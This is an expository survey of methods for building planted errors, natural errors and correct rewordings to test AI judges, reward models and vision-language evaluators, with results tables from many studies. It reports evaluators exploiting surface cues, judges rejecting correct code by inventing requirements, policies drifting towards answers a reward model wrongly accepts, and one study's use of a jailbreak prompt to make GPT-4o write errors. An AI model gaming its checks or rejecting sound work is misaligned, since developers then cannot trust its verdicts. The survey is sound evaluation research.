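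They then gave each model partial solutions that ended in an error and checked whether it recognised the mistake in its next step. Some of the errors were planted, and the others were natural errors made by a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 100% of the planted multiplication errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected only 40% of the natural ones.

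In multiplication, unrealistic errors can't explain the drop. The researchers studied the mistakes that models made, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and wrote a program to imitate them. For each of 100 natural errors, they ran the program 10,000 times on the same step. With Gemma 3, at least one run exactly reproduced the natural error for 99% of the errors.

A likely explanation is that the two kinds of error occur at different steps. The program planted errors at random steps. The model could do many of these correctly, so it could detect a mistake by comparing the step with its own answer. Natural errors occur at steps the model gets wrong, where its own answer may contain the same mistake. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the error.

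These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were checking work like their own. A separate evaluator with different weaknesses might do better, so the result is most worrying for developers who have a model judge the outputs of a closely related model. The training still helped, raising Sudoku accuracy by about ten points for two of the three models. But a developer who tested only on planted errors would have badly overestimated how many real errors the models could catch.

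### Plausible errors can cover too little

Asking experts whether each planted error looks realistic is a weak test of whether the whole set is realistic. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write wrong solutions to 37 introductory programming exercises. Two annotators sorted the errors by type. They also rated 401 programs for how well each error reflected a genuine beginner's misconception, without knowing whether Claude or a student had written the program. Claude's programs averaged 4.27 out of 5, and the students' averaged 3.78.

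| Type of error | Students (%) | Claude (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition | 24.9 | 46.4 |
| Boundary or edge case | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| Misunderstood task or algorithm | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Misused built-in method | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Variable scope | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Variable type | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Infinite loop | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3 | 7.1 |

Wrong conditions and boundary errors made up 68% of Claude's errors but 37% of the students'. Claude's range was narrower partly because the prompt specified exactly one error per program. This instruction also helps explain the ratings, since programs scored higher if they showed a single identifiable misconception, and real students' mistakes were often muddled and harder to identify. Other prompts might produce a wider range. Still, a test built from Claude's programs would have included almost no errors in variable scope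 or type, however convincing each program looked.

The simulated programs also resembled students' work less closely on the exercises students struggled with most. A tester who relies on simulation may therefore get the least realistic errors on the hardest tasks.

### When planting is the better choice

Testers need to plant errors that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. If a model recommends a fatal dose once in a million answers, a sample of practical size will contain too few examples to test a judge. Planting also lets the tester choose the type of error and where it appears. The tester can fill an empty row in the table of required differences, or put the same wrong dose in a short answer, a long answer and a table to see where the judge misses it.

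Knowing exactly where a solution first goes wrong is especially useful for training process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. Human annotators can find that step, but they are expensive. Cheaper methods estimate a step's quality by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, planted errors in logical arguments that a program could check:

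1. They generated a correct chain of reasoning in symbols and used an automated prover to verify every step.
2. They picked a step in the middle and corrupted it in a way that suited its logical form, for example by applying a rule backwards.
3. They checked that the corrupted step really was an error. For most types of error, this meant using the prover to confirm that the new conclusion did not follow from the earlier steps.
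4. They recomputed all the later steps as if the corrupted one were true.
5. They translated the correct and corrupted chains into English, using the same names and background.

The fourth step, carrying the error forward, keeps an evaluator from catching the error just by noticing that two lines disagree. Suppose a solution multiplies 20 kg by 5 mg per kg to get 100 mg a day, then splits this into two doses of 50 mg. If an editor changes only the 100 to 200, the next line still gives 50 mg, and an evaluator can spot the mismatch without checking the multiplication. If the editor also changes the doses to 100 mg, the only error left is in the multiplication.

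Chi and Wang tested their reward models on ordinary outputs, so the errors were natural. A language model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. Across seven logical reasoning benchmarks, the version based on Llama 3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 0.591, compared with 0.528 when the original model picked and 0.575 for the best alternative. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 0.615, 0.567 and 0.610, an advantage of only 0.005 over the best alternative.

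Training on planted errors can therefore help an evaluator find natural ones, though the benefit may shrink outside the field where the errors were planted. On a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, 20,000 training examples raised the Llama model's average score from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is still poor. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of errors in open-ended reasoning. The method also needs a checker as reliable as a prover, which most subjects don't have.

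### Combining three sources in one benchmark

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents *Plan-RewardBench*, which tests evaluators of AI agents on both planted errors and errors that models really make. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are records of an agent's messages, its calls to software tools and the results. The foils come from three sources.

| Source | How the foil arises | What it adds |
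|---|---|---|
| Natural attempts | Different models attempt the same task with the same tools | Realistic mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool |
| Rule-based changes | A fixed rule alters a trajectory, for example by dropping the user's budget limit | Known errors that a tester can reproduce |
| Minimal edits | A language model rewrites some of the agent's text in a highly rated trajectory but leaves the tool calls and results alone | Close pairs with one intended fault |

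Natural attempts make up 70% of all trajectories, including acceptable ones, while minimal edits make up 22% and rule-based changes 8%. The team discarded edited trajectories if the edit changed the user's request, accidentally contradicted a tool's output, or made the foil identifiable by its length or format.

It makes sense to use both sources, because natural attempts are the best guide to how often an evaluator will miss real mistakes, and planted errors can show which kinds it misses. As with mined foils, a tester should score each source separately.

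However, the way the natural errors were labelled weakens that part of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues had a panel of language models score every trajectory from 1 to 5, then paired high scorers with lower ones. They discarded cases that stayed ambiguous after a further review, and kept a pair only if another model-based comparison confirmed the order. A natural error that the whole panel misses can therefore end up in the preferred trajectory or drop out of the benchmark. They also had two people judge 291 of the pairs, and the two agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86). This agreement shows that most pairs had a clear answer, but it doesn't show how often the panel had chosen that answer.

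The team deliberately limited the safety family to 51 pairs, which test whether an evaluator prefers a proper refusal to unsafe help. Good foils of this type were rare, and pushing for more tended to produce uninformative or artificial ones. With so few pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The pairs are also poorly matched in length. The preferred trajectories average 1,219 tokens (words or parts of words) and the foils 2,233, whereas the averages in every other family are within about 5% of each other. An evaluator could therefore get some of the safety pairs right just by choosing the shorter trajectory.

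## Preventing an evaluator from passing without checking

Odd wording, bad grammar or an implausible claim can give a foil away, just as length can, and an evaluator that picks up on these cues can score well without checking anything. Removing the cues doesn't fully solve the problem, because an evaluator can also learn to reject any text that looks edited, including a correct answer that someone has only reworded.

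### Captions that a model could grade without the picture

The clearest case comes from tests of models such as CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image. By 2023, researchers had built several benchmarks to test whether these models could tell "a girl in white facing a man in black" from "a girl in black facing a man in white". Programs produced most of the foils by replacing a word, swapping two words, shuffling the word order or adding a "not". In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that many of these foils were strange. One reads "The grass is eating the horse", and another puts olives and grapes "inside a plate".

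Hsieh and colleagues used a blind baseline, which measures how well a model does without information the task requires, in this case the image. They used two text-only models, one that estimates how plausible a statement is (Vera) and one that checks grammar. Each model picked whichever of the two captions it scored higher. On 9 of the 10 benchmark tasks, a blind model outscored all 17 versions of CLIP they tested. A high score on those tasks was therefore poor evidence that a model had used the image.

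They then built a new benchmark, SugarCrepe, in three stages:

1. ChatGPT rewrote human captions by replacing, swapping or adding a detail, with instructions to keep the sentence fluent and sensible. The researchers left out shuffled captions, which are rarely fluent, and negated ones, because the word "not" marks the foil.
2. People compared the foils with the images and removed the mislabelled ones. If "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" becomes "a man and a girl", for example, the caption may still be true.
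3. A program balanced the remaining cues. For each pair, it subtracted the foil's plausibility score from the true caption's, and did the same with the grammar scores. It used the two differences as coordinates to place each pair on a grid. It then compared each cell with the one directly opposite across the origin, and randomly discarded pairs from the fuller cell until both held the same number.

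Suppose the true caption is clearly more plausible and more grammatical than the foil in 90 pairs, and the foil is more plausible and more grammatical by the same margins in another 30. Always choosing the more plausible caption would be right 75% of the time. After the program discards 60 of the 90 pairs, the same strategy is right half the time. On the 7,512 pairs in the finished benchmark, the grammar model scores 50.0% on every type of foil, and Vera scores between 49.2% and 49.6%.

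The two models' scores had to come out near 50% because the same models had done the filtering. The scores therefore can't rule out a cue that neither model measures, such as ChatGPT's writing style. Only a blind model that took no part in the filtering could test for such a cue.

SugarCrepe did change how effective a popular training method appeared to be. The method fine-tunes CLIP to reject foils made by rules, and the table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. SugarCrepe has no negated captions, so the last row uses captions with an added detail, the closest equivalent.

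| Foils used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on rule-made foils of the same kind | Accuracy on the closest SugarCrepe foils |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Swapped words | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| Negations | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 |

The model trained on negations became almost perfect at rejecting them but barely improved elsewhere. It had probably learned that captions containing "not" are wrong. Hsieh and colleagues attribute most of the other gains on the old foils to similar cues.

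### Current ways of removing the cues

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) returns to programmed swaps but applies them to captions simple enough to still make sense afterwards. "A red cube and a blue sphere" becomes "a blue cube and a red sphere", which has the same words, length and grammar. An image generator draws the true caption, and other models check that the right objects are there and have the right colours. These checks compare the image only with the true caption, not with the foil. That is enough when the two colours are clearly different, but the vocabulary includes both yellow and gold, and swapping those could produce a foil that some people would accept as correct. Such cases can't be common, since people got between 93.5% and 97.5% of the finished items right.

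As a blind baseline, Sbrolli and colleagues gave a language model, Gemma 3 12B, the captions without the image. It picked the true caption 51.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version of the test, the foils are all the other ways of combining the two objects and two colours, including repeats such as "a red cube and a red sphere". Gemma scored 6.5% on these sets of 16 captions, where guessing would give 6.3%. The researchers conclude that their captions contain no linguistic cues.

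That conclusion is too strong for the harder version. The true caption always names two different objects in two different colours, and 12 of the 16 captions repeat an object or a colour. Anyone who knows this can discard those 12, guess among the other four, and be right 25% of the time. Gemma could not discover the pattern because it had not trained on any of the items, but an evaluator fine-tuned on such foils could easily learn it. A blind baseline should therefore include a model trained on part of the foil set as well as one that is only prompted. The paper's formula also counts "a blue sphere and a red cube" as one of the 15 foils for "a red cube and a blue sphere", even though it is correct.

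An easier check is to measure a cue directly. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, needed hundreds of thousands of pairs and judged SugarCrepe's full procedure infeasible on that scale, so they compared the perplexity of true captions and foils. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. The difference was negligible when the foil changed an object or an attribute. When it changed a relation, such as "on" or "behind", perplexity alone was enough to distinguish a random true caption from a random foil about 63% of the time.

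The calculation used only the least detectable of the four foils for each caption, on the grounds that a blind model would have to reject all four to pass. But a blind model that could rule out the other three would improve its odds of guessing correctly from one in five to one in two. The average detectability of the four foils is therefore a better guide to how much a shortcut could raise the score.

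*FineGen* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks every foil against its image. It produces training data from about 10,000 photographs, each with one true description and ten foils. A vision-language model writes each foil by changing details of the description, such as a colour or a material. The same model then compares the foil with the image to confirm that it is false but still makes sense. If the foil fails, the model explains what is wrong, uses that explanation to revise the foil, and checks it again. This can catch a foil that is still true, such as "a playful dog" in place of "a happy dog", which a model couldn't detect without the image. The dataset cost about $100 in model use.

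People inspected 11,423 items from the dataset and found 377 errors, or 3.3%. That rate covers true descriptions, foils and short phrases such as "transparent glass", so the rate for foils alone could be higher. If all the errors had been in the 5,500 full descriptions, the rate there would be 6.9%. Kong and colleagues warn that any kind of error the verifier misses will remain in the data.

Checking a foil against the image shows that the foil is wrong, but not that an evaluator needs the image to reject it. For example, one true description in the dataset mentions a black swan with a red beak. A foil that changed the beak to blue would be false, but an evaluator that knows swans don't have blue beaks could reject it without seeing the image. Kong and colleagues do not report how well evaluators perform without the images, so it is unclear how often this happens.

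### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are also foils, and the usual blind baseline gives the model the options without the question. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that this test overstates how much models rely on shortcuts. Their example is a question about what belongs in a recycling bin, with the options used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. Without the question, a model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. But it might also work out that the other three can't be recycled, infer the question, and answer it properly.

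One study tested whether models that answer correctly without seeing the question are using a shortcut or inferring the question from the options. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) answered from the options alone and then guessed the question, and another model compared each guess with the real question. An item counted as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right option but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models got 83% of items right from the options alone, but only 6% of items counted as having a shortcut.

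The true figure could be higher. Balepur and colleagues also found that 47% of TruthfulQA's items appear online, so the models may have remembered some questions instead of inferring them. An item that an evaluator can solve without the question doesn't test whether it can check an answer against that question, even if the solution is clever.

The same study also examined MMLU-Pro, other researchers' attempt to repair weak questions in the exam benchmark MMLU. MMLU-Pro is harder and has new wrong options written by a language model. The average accuracy of ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, as intended, but two kinds of flaw became more common. The share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. The share with shortcuts stayed at 12%. In one question the correct answer is "zero",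 and a new "wrong" option, "does not change", means the same thing.

If a model that knows the answer picks each of two correct options equally often, an extra 12% of questions with a second correct answer would lower its score by six points, more than a third of the 16-point fall. The estimate is rough because language models did the checking, and even the best of them agreed only moderately with people about such flaws (Cohen's kappa of 0.53).

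Asking a model to fix the questions didn't work well either. Balepur and colleagues gave three models TruthfulQA questions and a list of the questions' flaws. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. A developer who replaces weak foils therefore needs to repeat every check on the new ones, including those the old ones passed.

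### Evaluators that reject correct rewordings

Even if a foil's wording doesn't give it away, an evaluator may react to the editing itself, as GPT-4-turbo seemed to do when it rejected harmlessly edited code. Adding hard positives, in this case edits that leave the text correct, exposes this problem.

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP and its variants in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. They took images with a true caption and a foil from existing benchmarks and added a correct rewording of the true caption, called a hard positive, to make about 56,000 sets. For "cutting board next to pan", the foil was "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive was "cutting board near pan". For "the crouched cat and the open door", the foil was "the open cat and the crouched door" and the hard positive was "the open door and the crouched cat".

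To pass the usual test, a model only has to score the true caption higher than the foil. In the stricter test, it must score both the true caption and the rewording higher than the foil. The table gives the percentage of word-replacement items that each model passed. SVLC and DAC-LLM are versions of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on foils, and the three rows below them show models that Kamath and colleagues trained.

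| Evaluator | Usual test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 44.5 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| CLIP trained on foils | 73.9 | 55.7 |
| CLIP trained on hard positives | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| CLIP trained on both | 69.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 97 | 97 |

Even guessing loses 17 points on the stricter test, which also counts correct rewordings, so some drop is expected. CLIP lost 15 points and DAC-LLM lost 39, which cut DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP from 26 points to two. DAC-LLM's average score was 0.160 for true captions, 0.134 for foils and 0.131 for correct rewordings, so it penalised harmless edits slightly more than harmful ones.

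Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Every edited caption in it was wrong, so the models could reduce their training loss just by detecting an edit. The fall was not always as large as 39 points. When the edits swapped phrases instead of replacing words, the fine-tuned models lost 12.5 points on average, not much more than CLIP's 10.9.

Compared with training on foils alone, adding hard positives to the training data improved the model's performance on the stricter test but worsened it on the usual one. Llama 2 wrote the hard positives, one for each of 591,753 captions. The model trained only on hard positives seems to have learned the opposite lesson from the model trained only on foils, that edits never matter.

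The benefit didn't carry over from one kind of edit to another. A model trained only on swaps, both harmful and harmless, passed 51.6% of the stricter word-replacement items, while one trained only on replacements passed 59.0%. Loose paraphrases were no substitute for small edits. With paraphrases added to its training, SVLC's score on the stricter test hardly changed for replacements (44.5% to 45.0%) and dropped from 61.6% to 45.4% for swaps.

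These models are small and old, but the explanation depends more on the data than on the model, and FineGen's mixture of one true description and ten edited foils has the same weakness. Training on it raised CLIP's accuracy on the hardest part of a separate benchmark from 20.1% to 34.5%, so the foils taught it something useful. Testing it on correct rewordings would show how much of that gain came from learning to reject edited descriptions.

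### Code reviewers that find faults in correct code

Language model judges can reject too much even without such training, as the models that reviewed hardware code in RTLReviewBench did. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the same tendency in ordinary software. They asked five models that could not run the code whether programs met their written requirements. The programs came from over 700 programming tasks in three benchmarks, and each task had a correct program and a buggy one.

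With the shortest prompt, the model only had to answer yes or no, while with the longest it also had to explain any "no" and then fix the program. The table gives error rates (%) on HumanEval, one of the benchmarks.

| Model | Missed errors, yes or no only | Missed errors, with explanation and fix | False rejections, yes or no only | False rejections, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
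| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 73.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4 | 0.6 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 | 5.5 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 35.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 84.1 |

With the longer prompt, all five models missed fewer bugs and rejected more correct programs. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the text that followed couldn't have caused the extra rejections. Perhaps the mention of a fix implied that something was broken. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects, reducing false rejections for Mistral and, slightly, for Gemini.

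None of these models is current. Some of the rejections may also have been fair, because a short task description can have more than one reading, and a program that passes the benchmark's tests may not satisfy every reading. On MBPP, another of the benchmarks, Claude rejected 58.5% of the correct programs even with the shortest prompt. When a judge rejects that many, a tester should reread some of the task descriptions before concluding that the judge is wrong.

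Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48% of them, the model claimed a flaw in the logic, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14% it cited a requirement that wasn't in the description, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and in 12% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

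These reasons suggest which hard positives to write. A correct program that omits a check nobody asked for would test whether a judge invents requirements. One with an unusual but valid boundary condition would test whether the judge works through the boundary or objects to anything unfamiliar.

### Why false rejections matter more when errors are rare

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are bad. If it misses 2% of the bad outputs and rejects 15% of the good ones, it catches 49 bad outputs but also rejects about 142 good ones. Someone who investigates all of the roughly 191 rejections will find nothing wrong in about three out of four.

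If b is the share of outputs that are bad, m the rate of missed errors and f the rate of false rejections, then

share of alarms that are right = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

In this example, 26% of the evaluator's alarms are right. Catching every error would hardly change that share, but reducing the false rejection rate to 5% would raise it to 51%. The problem would not show up in a test with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, where 87% of the same evaluator's alarms would be right.

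At GPT-4o's error rates on HumanEval, if 50 of 1,000 programs had bugs, the model would catch about 49 of them with the shortest prompt and reject 249 correct programs. With the longest prompt, it would catch all 50 but reject 695 correct programs. Almost 450 more false alarms might be acceptable if the one extra bug could kill someone and each alarm took a minute to check, but they would be unreasonable for most software.

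### Balancing foils and hard positives

A developer can calculate in advance how accurate an evaluator would be on a planned set if it didn't check the answers. The table gives the accuracy of two such evaluators that accept or reject one answer at a time. One rejects every answer, and the other rejects any answer that someone has edited.

| Answers for each question | Rejects everything | Rejects edited answers |
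|---|---|---|
| Correct original and edited foil | 50% | 100% |
| Correct original and ten edited foils | 91% | 100% |
| Correct original, hard positive and edited foil | 33% | 67% |
| Correct original, hard positive, edited foil and unedited wrong answer | 50% | 50% |

Only the last design holds both evaluators to 50%. It needs wrong answers that nobody has edited, and natural errors are the obvious source. The following rules help to keep both shortcuts from working, again with the example of a judge that grades answers about medicines:

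1. Produce the foils and the hard positives in the same way. If a language model changes "50 mg twice a day" to "500 mg twice a day", the same model should also change it to "100 mg a day in two equal doses". Every kind of edit in the foils needs a harmless counterpart, since tolerance of one kind may not extend to another.

2. Check the hard positives as carefully as the foils. A rewording can introduce an error, and a judge that notices it will be scored as wrong.

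3. When the judge compares two answers, pair some foils with a hard positive instead of the original. Both answers then carry the marks of editing, and the judge can't use them to choose. Including several correct answers to the same question, as the Ties subset of the benchmark RewardBench 2 does, also shows whether the judge penalises harmless differences.

4. Choose a blind baseline that lacks what the judge is supposed to use. If the judge checks answers against a leaflet, withhold the leaflet. If it relies on its own knowledge of medicine, another strong model is no use as a baseline, because it may simply know the dose. A small classifier that uses only features such as length, punctuation and common words is better.

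5. Train one blind model on part of the set and test it on the rest, keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split. With 400 test pairs, chance alone can easily produce a score between 45% and 55%, so only a score outside that range is good evidence of a cue.

6. If a blind model does beat chance, find the cue and change how the foils are produced before filtering anything. If filtering is still necessary, remove pairs symmetrically, as Hsieh and colleagues did, and then test the result with a blind model that the filter didn't use.

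7. Score the judge by consistency, as with contrast sets. With the four answers in the last row of the table, both lazy evaluators then score zero. Report the two error rates separately as well, and use the formula above to work out how many alarms would be right at the error rate expected in use.

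## Choosing foils for reward model benchmarks and language model judges

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, and that score depends on the benchmark's foils. Foils also matter when a language model judge ranks other models, because the judge compares each model's answers with answers from another source, which serve as the foils.

### Nine pairings of style and substance

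Early benchmarks often paired a strong model's response with a weak model's, so an evaluator could pass by recognising the strong model's style. To prevent this, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write both the correct and the incorrect response to most of the prompts in *RM-Bench*. For mathematics and code, they sampled responses until they had one that was right and one that was wrong. For chat questions, they used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o introduce factual errors, and people checked that the errors were there. The main exception was harmful requests, for which a model without safety training wrote the foils.

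In one of their examples, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same statement with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong statement raised its score to 4.66.

To separate the two effects, GPT-4o rewrote every response in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt.

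| Correct response | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A preference for elaborate style helps the evaluator on the easy pairs, where the correct response is the more elaborate one, and hurts it on the hard pairs. The gap between the two scores measures how much style affects the evaluator's verdicts, and its sign shows which style the evaluator prefers. The first row below is a made-up evaluator that looks only at style, and the other rows are from the benchmark's 2024 results.

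| Evaluator | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the elaborate style, otherwise guesses | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the highest average of the nearly 40 evaluators tested, but it did worse than guessing on the hard pairs and was right on only 28.4% of those in mathematics. The last two evaluators have almost the same average but opposite biases, since SOLAR did better when the correct response was the plainer one. A developer who looked only at the averages would have missed this difference.

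The two responses in a normal pair share a style category but can differ in length. Detailed chat responses average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when incorrect, so an evaluator that prefers longer responses could still lose some points on these pairs. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, and a summary of a wrong answer can leave out the error, which would make the foil an acceptable response.

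Liu and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how well a language model performs after training with a given reward model. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51).

### Three foils for every correct response

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs of the original RewardBench with sets of four responses. Outside the Ties domain, an evaluator has to score one correct response above three foils, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. Each of the six domains has its own method for producing foils.

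| Domain | Prompts | Where the foils come from | How the labels were checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models' ordinary mistakes, and answers from models told to make subtle errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Answers that break a stated rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tested the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | Models' wrong answers | Majority vote, then a person read every item |
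| Safety | 450 | Answers that comply with requests a model should decline | GPT-4o with written criteria, and people read half |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered version of the prompt | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | People checked the items |

The Factuality domain includes both planted and natural errors. When each kind was tested alone, reward models found the natural errors harder to detect, which matches the results on hardware code. Malik and colleagues kept the planted errors because natural errors alone gave too few items. They also dropped about 30% of the items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about them. This removed mislabelled foils, but probably also some real errors that one of the two models had missed.

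For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a foil might break the instruction but be much better in other respects, and it would be unclear which response should score higher.

In every item in the Safety domain, the correct response declines the request, at least in part, and the three foils comply. An evaluator that always preferred refusals would therefore do very well, even though it would wrongly prefer a refusal when asked how to kill an enemy in a video game. RM-Bench tests for this error with 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, and uses refusals as the foils.

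Focus foils resemble mined foils in that both are reasonable answers to a different question. They were fairly easy for reward models, several of which scored above 90%, but most of the leading models scored around 40% on precise instruction following.

### Scoring several correct answers

The Ties domain tests whether an evaluator has arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. One prompt, for example, asks for a colour of the rainbow and has seven correct answers. The score depends on whether the evaluator rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

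Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 3 and "brown" 2.5. Both correct answers score above the wrong one, so the model passes the first part. But red scores 2 points above green, while green scores only 0.5 above brown, so the model fails the second. Training with this reward model would push a language model towards saying "red" much harder than away from saying "brown". Ordinary pairs, each with one correct answer and one foil, would not reveal the problem.

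### Reading the 20-point fall

Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of that drop comes from the format. An evaluator has to beat three foils at once instead of one, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much harder the new foils are.

Comparisons within RewardBench 2 avoid this problem, and one shows how training pairs affect which errors a reward model detects. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on two different preference datasets. The best model trained on the Skywork data scored 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on Factuality, while the best one trained on the Tulu data scored 71.3 and 74.3. Training on both datasets gave 88.9 and 73.3, close to the better score in each domain. The datasets differ in size and prompts as well as in foils, so the foils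 may not explain the whole difference.

### When a high score does not carry over to training

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model, which researchers call the policy.

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its performance in the first use well. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses (best-of-16) on seven standard tests, the correlation between benchmark score and results was 0.87. For the second use, they trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 reward models, four of which are in the table. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on the tests in the last column, which are different from the best-of-16 tests.

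| Reward model's starting point | Its training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The reward model in the first row was the best of the 17 on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, but it improved the policy by less than half a point. The one in the last row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark but improved the policy by six points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, because the first reward model started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy did, although both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. The third row shows a smaller loss when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used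 in PPO.

Only three of the 17 reward models had a different lineage, and the researchers tested only one policy, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with another setting for how far the policy may move from its starting point. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model related to the policy, instead of using the high scorer directly.

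A possible explanation is that the policy drifts during PPO towards wrong answers that its reward model accepts, and the benchmark's fixed set of foils may not include those answers. The experiment doesn't show why a shared lineage would protect against this.

### How good the compared responses should be

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied which test responses best predict the results of using a reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, they trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. This gave 90 combinations in which they could measure both a copy's accuracy and how much true reward a policy lost by relying on that copy.

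On RewardBench's own responses, reward models' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. Models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in taking test responses from the model that the developer is going to train. For best-of-n, responses from that model gave a correlation of 0.64, while those from Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, gave 0.70. For PPO, the model's own responses gave the higher correlation, at 0.65 compared with 0.53 for Vicuna-7B. This result doesn't conflict with the finding about the reward model's lineage, because it concerns which model wrote the test responses. All of the reward models in the study had the same starting point as the policy.

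The quality of the responses mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by the true standard and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n contained a middling response and a poor one, while those for PPO contained a very good response and a middling one. They suggest this is because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish between responses that are all fairly good.

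For the judge that grades answers about medicines, this would mean that a test built from gross errors could be enough if the judge is used to choose among a weak model's drafts, but not if it is used to train a model that already gets most doses right. That model's remaining errors would be subtler, so the foils should be subtler too.

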